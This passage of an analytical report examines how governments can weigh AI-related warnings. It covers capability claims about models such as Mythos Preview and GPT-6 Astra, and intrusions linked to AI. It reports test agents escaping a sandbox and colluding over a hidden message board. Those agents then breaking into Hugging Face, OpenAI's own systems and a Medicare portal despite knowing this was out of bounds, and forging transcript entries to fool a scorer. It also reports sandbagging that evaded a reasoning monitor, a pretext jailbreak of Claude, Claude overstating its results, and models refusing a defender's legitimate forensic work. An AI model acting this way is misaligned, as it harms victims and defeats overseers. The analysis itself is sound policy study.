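A state with a fiftieth of the copies instead of a fifth would notice only after about 37 days. That state relies on the sender's warnings the longest, and its smaller stake also makes those warnings less informative. Suppose the sender's stake is 0.8, the receiver's is 0.5, and the rivalry gain is 0.05. The sender says "mild" below a severity of 0.14 and "grave" above it. Without a warning, the receiver would respond at a level of 0.25, and "grave" raises that only to 0.28. If the rivalry gain is 0.125 or more, the sender's warnings carry no information.

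A sender that fears for its own AI industry may be easier to believe. If its rivalry gain is −0.1 and it uses the same two words, it says "grave" only above a severity of 0.41, and the receiver responds to that word with 0.35. Officials should therefore give an alarming warning more weight when they know it embarrasses the government sending it.

The sender's denial of a deliberate release stays outside this analysis throughout.

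The sender's announcement that the outbreak is over is cheap talk again. A sender that would suffer from a second wave has a reason not to give the all-clear too early, but it may also be impatient to restore trade and network connections. The receiver can check whether the sender lifts restrictions on its own hospitals and power companies before asking others to do so. It can also wait. In the first example, a single surviving copy that kept doubling every three days would become visible again within about 27 days, so a quiet month is good evidence that nothing is spreading at that rate. It doesn't rule out a copy that has stopped replicating or sits on a machine that is switched off.

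## Sorting the discovery of a dangerous capability

A warning about a newly discovered capability concerns only what a model could do, whereas warnings about thefts and outbreaks describe something that has already happened. The receiver therefore has no traces on its own machines to examine, but it usually has more time to respond. Its deadline T depends on when somebody dangerous is likely to get the same capability, which may take months, or days if thieves take the model.

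### How developers find a dangerous capability

Testers give a model tasks that stand in for harmful actions. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, it tries to take over a whole simulated network step by step.

Developers compare the results with thresholds they set beforehand. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, now has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

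Test results can overstate a capability. ExploitBench gives a model known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, and asks it to turn them into attacks. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, got full marks, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that memorization may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI built a second test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor.

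Results can also understate a capability, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. On a test of hands-on biological knowledge, Astra answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly, or 90 per cent if each refusal counts as a correct answer. OpenAI's threshold was 80 per cent, so whether Astra reached it depends on how the tester counts refusals. A model might also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to fail some questions and hide this, a monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate failures in one test.

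Unlike the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model, an honest developer can therefore be wrong in either direction.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while an earlier Anthropic model had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

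They also reported thousands of serious flaws in other software. More than 99 per cent of the flaws they had found were still unrepaired, so they withheld the details and acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. Outsiders could immediately check a few repaired flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For others, Anthropic published hashes and promised to replace each with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

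By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger held 7,349 hashes (Anthropic, 2026). The company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and knew of repairs to 629 of them. Security firms it hired had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94 per cent. Withdrawn entries stay on the list, marked as such, so readers can see how often the company retracted a claim.

The ledger is good evidence, with two weaknesses. The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared. Confirming a flaw also shows only that it exists, not that a model found it. A company could employ people to find a dozen such flaws, but finding thousands within months would take an enormous staff.

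Britain had better evidence because AISI received early access to the model and could test it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

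With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. AISI had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network, which had no active defenders. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This claim is more modest than Anthropic's, but the two don't conflict, because finding flaws in software is a different task from taking over a network.

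*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, objected that the model's 244-page system card, the developer's report on its tests, gave no count of unknown flaws, and that the "thousands" appeared only in launch announcements. The objection was fair in April, but the ledger has since addressed much of it.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave its warning in two stages. On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold, the first model it had placed at that level.

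The strongest evidence came from OpenAI's own experts, who gave Astra software but no ideas about how to attack it. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. It also took control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

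Outside testers were less sure about the best-protected targets. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The threshold is defined in terms of well-protected systems, and one of its conditions requires "many" of them. Judging whether Astra meets it therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's own tests.

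Foreign officials could check little of this. OpenAI withheld the product names, settings and methods because attackers could use them before anyone fixed the flaws. Unlike Anthropic in April, OpenAI published no hashes with either announcement. If it later names the flaws, the maintainers it notified could confirm when they heard, but other readers would have to trust the maintainers.

Astra's full cyber capabilities went first to a small group of testers. The public version has safeguards that are likely to interrupt some legitimate work too, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Astra had undergone a voluntary White House review and that officials had asked for no changes to the safeguards, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra modelini duyurdu! Üst düzey güvenlik açıklarını buluyor*.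 AISI also tested Astra, and its results were reported at the end of September in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026).

### How governments without access responded

Most governments had no access to either model for testing. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, a law firm's commentary, notes that governments disagreed about Mythos but thought they needed independent verification. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity centre, had no such verification. On 4 September it passed on OpenAI's designation and test scores, and advised organisations to prepare for more AI-driven attacks (ThaiCERT, 2026).

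China had less access than most. Anthropic does not officially offer its Claude models there. In June the company said that the US government had ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the successors to Mythos Preview (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* sets out the order). South China Morning Post's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs create new hurdles* explains that Fable 5, the version for wider use, detects questions about cybersecurity and downgrades the request, so a Chinese tester who got around the ban would mostly have been testing that filter.

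Chinese officials still took the capability seriously. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports on a September article by Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security. Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He wrote that some countries could now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. He also criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems".

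Chen, who had no known access to the models, repeated the American companies' claim but presented Mythos Preview as a weapon in foreign hands, whereas Anthropic had presented it as a reason for everyone to repair their software. His article is weak evidence that Beijing had verified anything, since an intelligence chief has his own reasons to stress foreign threats.

### Grading the claims

| Claim | Grade at first | What could change it |
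|---|---|---|
| The model did well on a particular test | Provable, if the sender lets the receiver's experts repeat the test | The sender grants access |
| The model can break into well-protected systems | Provable in part, as the sender reveals flaws after their repair | Another developer's model can do the same |
| Nobody dangerous can use the model | Unprovable | A leak could disprove it |
| The sender will not use the model against the receiver | Unprovable | An attack that the receiver traces to the sender could disprove it |

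The British institute's report is useful to a third government only as far as that government trusts it. Suppose Chinese officials think there is an even chance that the capability is real. They are sure Britain would publish such a report if it is, and think there is a one in four chance that Britain would do so to help an ally if it isn't. L is then 4, and the probability they give to the capability being real rises from 50 to 80 per cent. British officials saw the tests, so they already know how the model scored.

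### What it costs to prove a capability

The most convincing proof that a model can break into a system is a working attack on that system. Like the hospital attack tool, it would arm a rival until the software's users had installed a repair. The cost of showing evidence, k, is therefore very high at first and falls as repairs spread. Once everyone has repaired the flaw, k is almost zero, but the receiver no longer needs the warning.

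A simulated network avoids this problem because it contains no secrets about real software. The receiver could build the network itself, send it over and ask for a record of the attack. Human experts might do the work in place of the model, but the receiver could make this difficult by setting a short deadline. If it sent 50 networks as hard as AISI's and wanted the results in 12 hours, more than 80 experts would have to work without a break. Neither government has tried this, as far as public accounts show.

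Even a harmless test shows the receiver how good the sender's best model is. A government that fears a race may want to convince its rival of the danger without revealing the size of its lead.

### When news of a lead makes a race more dangerous

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's finding that close rivals cut safety helps in deciding how much of a lead to reveal. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft by the same team, models two competitors. Each has a capability and chooses how much effort, from 0 to 1, to put into safety. That effort is subtracted directly from its performance. If the winner chose 0.7, its technology has a 70 per cent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster in which both sides lose everything.

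Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival that succeeds safely is worth 1 minus the enmity between the two, so at an enmity of 0.9 it is worth only 0.1. A competitor whose performance is ahead by d wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−D × d)),

where D is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead counts. At a D of 3 a lead of 0.25 gives a 68 per cent chance of winning, and at a D of 6 it gives 82 per cent.

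The table gives the chance of disaster calculated from these equations when enmity is 0.9 and both sides are aware of the gap. A capability gap of 1 means the leader could take every precaution and still perform as well as a rival that took none.

| Gap in capability | Disaster risk at D = 3 | Disaster risk at D = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 46% |
| 1 | 9% | 10% |

Doubling D hardly changes the risk when the capability gap is 1, but more than doubles it when the sides are equally capable. The team compared this with a race in which each side knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities spread between 0 and 1.44, sharing the information made disaster more likely when D was above about 6 and less likely in less decisive races.

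A sender might therefore expect proof of a large lead to calm a rival and proof of a small lead to alarm it. Some American officials already talk as if the race were highly decisive. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Bessent as saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

But several of the model's assumptions don't fit a warning well. The model compares races in which both sides know everything with races in which neither knows about the other. A warning informs only the receiver, who can then compare the sender's score with its own, while the sender still has to guess the gap. The model also assumes the information is true. A warning that the receiver doesn't believe may change nothing, and a sender might invent a lead to discourage a rival.

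The disaster also differs, because in the basic race model it comes from the winner's own carelessness, while a warning like Anthropic's is mostly about other people misusing an AI model. A second version, in which the loser's safety effort also counts, is closer because criminals could steal from either side. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's effort matters more, since each side relies on the other to be careful.

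The model's most important omission is any way for either side to protect itself. A real receiver can repair its software once it knows where the danger lies, which is the main reason to warn it. The model is therefore a poor guide to whether a state should send a warning, but it is useful for deciding what the warning should include. A sender can name the software that needs repair without mentioning how its AI model scored or how quickly it worked.

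### Estimating the stakes

Both states have a stake because they run much of the same software. Browsers, the Linux operating system and the open-source tools on Anthropic's ledger are used almost everywhere, and anyone can use an open-source repair. Small groups can already use AI to look for flaws. Martin reports that Anthropic found a Chinese-speaking group using Claude to discover several unknown flaws in a major security product, and identified two of its members as undergraduates in Hunan. He also notes that reports of flaws had reached record levels since June without a matching rise in attacks, so the harm may be smaller or slower than the warnings suggest.

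The state that holds the model also gains the ability to attack the receiver through flaws nobody else knows about, so the sign of the rivalry gain g depends on how the receiver responds. If the receiver repairs its systems, it removes flaws that the sender's spies might have used, and g is negative. If it slows its own AI laboratories, the sender's lead grows and g is positive.

Suppose both stakes are 0.8, and g is −0.1 for repairs and 0.1 for a slowdown. A sender that expects the receiver to repair its systems calls a hazard "grave" only if its severity is above 0.75. If the sender expects a slowdown, the threshold is 0.25. It therefore calls a hazard with a severity of 0.5 "mild" when it expects repairs and "grave" when it expects a slowdown. Officials should ask what response the sender expects from them before they decide how much to infer from its words.

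The company's interests may differ from its government's. A frightening capability is good publicity, but withholding a model reduces sales. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Those steps make the warnings more believable than words alone, but they don't prove them true, because a limited release can also build demand and OpenAI began offering Astra two days after the designation.

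### How long until the receiver can test the claim itself

The receiver's own developers may eventually build a model that can do the same thing, and AISI's tests give one measure of how long this takes. According to AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts by May 2026, matching Mythos Preview's first result within two months of Anthropic's announcement. By then, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished that network in 6 of 10 attempts and become the first model to complete a second, harder one.

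The lag of less than two months was between two American companies on one test, and both had been working on their models long before either announcement. A Chinese developer might be further behind. But to check a warning, the receiver needs only to reach the capability the warning described, not to match the sender's newest model.

Whether the receiver can test the claim in time also depends on when criminals will have such a model. Suppose they will have one 12 months after the warning, and the receiver needs 6 months to repair its most important systems. It must start repairs by month 6, so T is month 6. If its developers are 2 months behind the sender, officials can wait and test the claim. If they are 8 months behind, officials must decide 2 months before they can test it. Anthropic knew of repairs to only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported by November, so repairs may well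 take a long time.

A short lag is also bad, because if several developers can build the model, thieves have more places to steal it from and one developer may publish its weights. So the receiver may become able to check the warning at about the time the danger becomes urgent.

### Why cheap-talk analysis fits best here

A warning about a newly discovered capability fits Crawford and Sobel's model better than a warning about a theft or an outbreak does. The sender knows more than the receiver, which has no copied file or infected machine to examine. The central claim is about severity, and the sender doesn't have to blame anyone. Both states fear misuse by criminals, but they disagree about how strongly to respond.

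With stakes of 0.8 and a g of 0.1 in either direction, the model allows at most two messages, and OpenAI's framework also has two named levels. The match is a coincidence, since OpenAI chose its levels for its own reasons. A foreign official should still read "Critical" as a wide range, because an AI system that barely meets the threshold gets the same label as one far beyond it.

The claim would become provable if the receiver's experts could test the model, and visible if the receiver's own developers caught up before T. Either change would take it out of this class. So would an agreement to report every finding above a fixed threshold automatically, although the sender could still influence how hard anyone looked. A designation from OpenAI alone is only a weak commitment of this kind, because a company can rewrite its own framework.

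The class can also depend on how far the hazard is shared. If the receiver uses none of the affected software, the warning belongs under bargaining. If someone steals the model, the sender will also have to explain who took it.

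## Sorting attacks carried out with AI: hostile campaigns and agents acting without authority

An intrusion leaves traces on the victim's own machines, so a government warned of one can usually confirm for itself that it happened. The disputes are about who did it and whether it was intentional. AI agents make both questions harder to settle, because an agent can break into a foreign system without anyone ordering it to. Officials may therefore find much the same traces after an espionage campaign as after a laboratory test that went wrong.

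### GTG-1002

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to run most of an espionage campaign. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, spent ten days tracing it, banned the accounts and notified authorities and some of the affected organisations. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

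Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. In one example the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Claude was trained to refuse such work, but the hackers got past this by posing as employees of security firms testing defences.

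The published evidence was thin. The 13-page report describes the campaign stage by stage, but names no victims and gives no technical traces, such as internet addresses or file hashes, that other defenders could search for. It also does not explain why Anthropic blamed the Chinese state. The company inferred the AI's share of the work from the speed and volume of requests, which outsiders could not see. The group relied mostly on freely available security tools, so finding one on a victim's machine would not help identify the attacker.

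Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that defenders could do little with the report without technical traces. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suspected an attempt to frighten politicians into regulating open models out of existence. Anthropic had something to gain, and it ends the report by arguing that defenders need Claude. But it also admits that the hackers got past its safeguards with a simple pretence, and that Claude often exaggerated its successes to them and sometimes invented them. Anthropic would probably have left out these failures if it had wanted only to advertise its model.

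Claude's exaggerations also matter to anyone who receives a warning, because an AI attacker's notes may list stolen passwords that never worked. A government that copied those notes into a warning could, in good faith, report damage that never happened. The victims' machines are better evidence of what the attacker did.

Chinese officials regularly reject accusations of state hacking as groundless, and a denial of that kind tells the receiver nothing about GTG-1002.

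### One warning, three receivers

Suppose that in September 2025 Washington had passed Anthropic's findings to Beijing, to a government with a ministry the hacking group had broken into, and to a government with no known victims.

| | Victim state | Uninvolved state | Accused state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intrusions happened | Visible, once it knows where to look | Provable, if a victim shares its records | Provable, if a victim shares its records; already known if it ordered them |
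| AI did most of the work | Provable in part, from Anthropic's records | Provable in part, from Anthropic's records | Provable in part, from Anthropic's records |
| The Chinese state was behind it | Unprovable in the first days | Unprovable in the first days | It can ask its own agencies |
| Stake in stopping the campaign | High | Low, unless it is a later target | None, if the campaign was its own |

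The victim state can search its ministry's network that night and remove the intruders. It needs to know who sent them only if it wants to retaliate. Anthropic could help identify the sender by providing account records, such as payment details, login times and internet addresses. These would raise the probability of Chinese involvement but would not prove it, because an impostor could rent Chinese internet addresses and work Beijing office hours.

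An uninvolved state can't check the claim that matters most to it, that it may be attacked next. Washington would be glad to see other governments distrust Chinese technology, and when the stakes are low, even a small gain over a rival can make a warning without evidence worthless. The uninvolved state should ask for technical traces that it can look for on its own networks. It should also be careful about treating agreement between governments as further evidence, since two victim governments that blame China after reading the same Anthropic records add little to what Anthropic said.

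Beijing is the only receiver that could find out quickly whether a Chinese agency was responsible. If one was, the matter belongs under bargaining, as it does when the receiver has stolen a model's weights. If none was, Beijing has learned that somebody is using its name, or that hackers on its territory are working without its permission, and it may want to stop them. Its inquiry would persuade nobody else, though, because a guilty government would also claim to have found nothing.

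### The Hugging Face break-in, date by date

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face raised the opposite problem, because the attack had a known source but apparently nobody had intended it. Within seven weeks, the victim, the developer and outside investigators had each published an account, so the claims can be sorted again as of each publication date.

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet. On 8 July agents found a way out. Many also found an unintended way to leave one another messages. Between 11 and 13 July they used login details that other people had left exposed online, and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems, to get into its servers and copy private data and code. Nobody had yet made any claim about the attack, and OpenAI did not know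 it was responsible.

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events and reported it to the police, but did not know which model had been used. Commercial AI models had refused to help with the analysis because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender pasting in attack commands from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. A government without such a model ready might have taken days longer to reach the same conclusion.

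For the next four days the victim knew that an AI had attacked it, but nobody had admitted to the attack. If the servers had belonged to a government on bad terms with Washington, its officials would have had to decide in that time whether to treat the intrusion as hostile.

OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies found the link. On 17 July, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alarm went off on OpenAI's own network. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these logins after the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Because the two companies had collected these matching records separately,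 OpenAI could prove that day that the attack had come from its agents.

OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted its part on 21 July, saying that the models had gone to extreme lengths to find the answers to their test and that it had seen no evidence of any other aim. Outsiders then had little besides the company's word. A week later, Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who had worked on Hugging Face's own analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. His remark carried more weight because it came from the victim, but it didn't rule out espionage, since a competent spy would also avoid breaking things.

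On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent one. The claims in the table are graded from Hugging Face's point of view.

| Date | "An AI did it" | "It was ours" | "It was not deliberate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July, attack | Visible, but nobody has analysed the logs | Nobody has said it | Nobody has said it |
| 16 July, victim's disclosure | Visible, from the pattern of events | Nobody has said it | Nobody has said it |
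| 20–21 July, OpenAI's finding | Visible | Provable, from matching records | Unprovable; rests on OpenAI's word |
| 26 August, the two reports | Visible | Provable | Provable in part, from instructions and transcripts |

### What outside investigators could examine

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did and the reasoning they wrote down beforehand. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

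The agents' instructions are the most direct evidence of intent. Each agent had instructions to attack its practice target through one particular weakness, with a warning that any other method would fail the test. Many of the tasks could not be completed that way, which no one had intended. About 1,200 agents used the message board to look for ways to cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway.

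"It was not deliberate" therefore means different things for the people and the agents. The evidence supports the claim that no person ordered the attack, but the agents did not act by mistake, since they pursued a plan they had recognised as out of bounds. A foreign government deciding whether to retaliate cares mainly about whether anyone ordered the attack, but it also needs to know whether the agents would do the same again.

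The reasons for the attack are less settled. In July OpenAI thought that the agents were trying to get the test's answers. METR concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described their conduct as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". A government that had repeated the July explanation to a rival would have had to correct it five weeks later, and the rival might have concluded that the first explanation was a lie.

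METR disclosed the limits of its inquiry. OpenAI chose the period METR examined, 26 June to 13 July, which left out related incidents in May and the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, and it cut some details of how the main model had been trained and used. METR stated that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

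The records were also imperfect. The agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, so some worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries. Those METR found were all small and easy to spot, but it could not rule out better forgeries. A receiver usually asks whether a dishonest government might have altered a log, but here the developer could have passed on false entries in good faith.

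METR also had far too much material to read, so it gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It warned that these analysts might have been too charitable to the agents they were studying. A rival government would probably not accept a conclusion that depended on the accused company's own model.

### Who ignored the warning signs

There is evidence that nobody ordered the attack, but also that OpenAI was careless. In May an internal OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders looked into suspicious activity from the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI shut that service down, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on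 7 July, the day before agents reached the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several signals.

OpenAI explained that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not understood what the message board meant. The admission makes its account easier to believe, since a company inventing a cover story would be unlikely to include it. Between states, a similar admission would also raise a new suspicion, because a government that wanted to harm a rival could let a careless test continue and call the result an accident. The instructions would look innocent because the government would never have ordered any harm.

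### The Australian Medicare portal

The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to search its records for other cases, and it found one that the victim had never noticed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates in Australian time, based on emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

Early on 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and copied public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed an inbox that the agency responsible for Medicare kept for security tips from the public.

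Staff opened the email the next afternoon and began testing on Monday 14 September. On the 15th they confirmed the weakness. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September, Australian time, and promised to examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

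The claims changed class in a different order from those about Hugging Face:

- On 19 June all three were out of reach for Canberra. It didn't know that anything had happened, and neither did OpenAI.
- On 12 August OpenAI could have supported all three from its own records, but Australia still had no reason to look.
- On 10 September the email made the intrusion checkable, because it described how the model had got in and mentioned a small test file that it had created on the server. It also made "it was ours" easy to believe, since OpenAI had nothing to gain by confessing to somebody else's intrusion.
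- On 15 September the weakness was confirmed. That did not by itself show who had used it, but OpenAI had offered supporting evidence, and the government began a forensic investigation.

The claim that the act was not deliberate still rested mainly on OpenAI's statement that its models had taken actions it "did not intend". Australian ministers readily accepted this. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia, an American ally, had no obvious reason to suspect espionage aimed at health statistics. A Chinese ministry receiving the same email might have asked why an American system was reading files on its server, and why the company had waited a month to mention it.

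The email's route also matters for the channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up, because even an accurate, detailed and easily checked warning can go unread if it reaches the wrong inbox.

### Whether the law required a report

Reporting was probably not mandatory in the Hugging Face case. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines state laws from California, New York and Illinois, which define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, from bodily injury up to mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

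Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the attack might meet some parts of that definition but arguably not all. Public reports at the time did not state whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's August findings about falsified transcripts strengthen the case for deception. They are weaker evidence of greater catastrophic risk, the requirement Arnold and Llerena thought hardest to meet. Even when the laws apply, they require little more than a date and a short summary.

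The Medicare intrusion fits these definitions no better, since it injured nobody and is not known to have exposed patient records. California's law was not yet in force when Anthropic reported GTG-1002. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the European Union's AI Act also requires harm to have happened already for every kind of serious incident, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. Australia's government plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027.

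When companies have no duty to report, a receiver can infer little from silence, because the sender may have no evidence to show. Between June and August OpenAI had not found the intrusion in its records, so the American government could not have learned of it from OpenAI. A rival that discovered such an intrusion first and took Washington's silence as a sign of guilt would have been wrong.

### Why "it was an accident" tends to remain cheap talk

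A guilty government will call the attack an accident as readily as an innocent government will. A denial could still be useful evidence if the risk of being caught lying deterred guilty governments, but a government that has secretly attacked a rival has already accepted much greater risks than that.

It is also hard to prove that nobody gave an order. The sender can show the agents' instructions, but an order could have reached them by another route or been in a version of the instructions that wasn't handed over. The best evidence is in a developer's raw records, which reveal how it trains its models. OpenAI withheld some of that information even from the readers of a report it had invited. An American government would be much more reluctant to show such records to Beijing, so a refusal would be only weak evidence of guilt.

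OpenAI was believable in July largely because Hugging Face had its own logs, had no long-standing quarrel with OpenAI, and could see no reason why the company would want to rob it. Without those conditions, many officials would reach a different conclusion from the same transcripts.

A receiver doesn't have to be certain, however. Let p be the probability that the attack was deliberate, D the benefit of retaliating if it was, and C the cost of retaliating if it was not. Retaliation pays if

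p × D > (1 − p) × C, or p > C/(C + D).

If D is twice C, the threshold is one in three, so officials who think there is a 40 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate will retaliate. A denial that a guilty government would also send leaves them at 40 per cent. Evidence twice as likely to come from an innocent sender as from a guilty one lowers their estimate to 25 per cent, so they will not retaliate, even though the evidence does not prove innocence.

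### Evidence that could support the claim

A warning about an intrusion that the victim has not noticed is probably the best evidence a sender can offer that it was an accident. Suppose officials put the chance of an accident at only 20 per cent. They believe that an innocent government would report an undetected intrusion half the time, and a guilty one would do so one time in fifty, since spies rarely give away their access. L is then 25, and the probability of an accident rises to 86 per cent. If the victim has already found the intrusion, nearly every sender will call it an accident. If an innocent government always would and a guilty one would nine times in ten, the probability rises only from 20 to about 22 per cent.

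By this test the Medicare email, though late, was stronger evidence of good faith than the July admission about Hugging Face. A guilty government might still disclose a minor intrusion to gain trust, or confess because it had learned that the victim was about to find out.

Several other kinds of evidence would help:

- **Records fixed in advance.** A developer could publish regular hashes of its agents' instructions and transcripts, as it could for its network logs. This doesn't exclude a second, secret set, or entries that the agents falsified before anyone computed the hash.
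- **Damage to the sender's own side.** OpenAI's agents also attacked OpenAI's systems, which a directed operation would be unlikely to do. A rival would want some evidence of this beyond the company's report.
- **Costly steps afterwards.** OpenAI locked down the weights of the models involved and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the main one. A government that valued such a model as a weapon would be reluctant to do that, although outsiders can't easily confirm that no copy is still running.
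- **An investigator whose scope the accused did not set.** METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and submit the most serious ones to deeper inquiry, ideally by independent researchers, into what drove the agents, according to The Decoder. Between rivals, the victim would also need a say in which dates and records the investigators see.

Known accidents make it more plausible that the next intrusion is also an accident. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. If accidental intrusions became ten times as common while disguised attacks became no more common, officials who would once have put the chance of an accident at 20 per cent should start at about 71 per cent. But a state planning an attack can also see that accidents are common, which makes it easier to disguise the attack as one. If states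 exploit this, disguised attacks will become more common too.

Officials can wait a while before deciding whether anyone intended the attack, because the first steps are the same either way. They can close the weakness, replace the stolen passwords, and ask the sender to stop the agents and hand over the addresses they used. The victim can then check its own machines to see whether the intrusion has stopped, but that would not show the attack was unintended, because a guilty government could call off its agents just as quickly.
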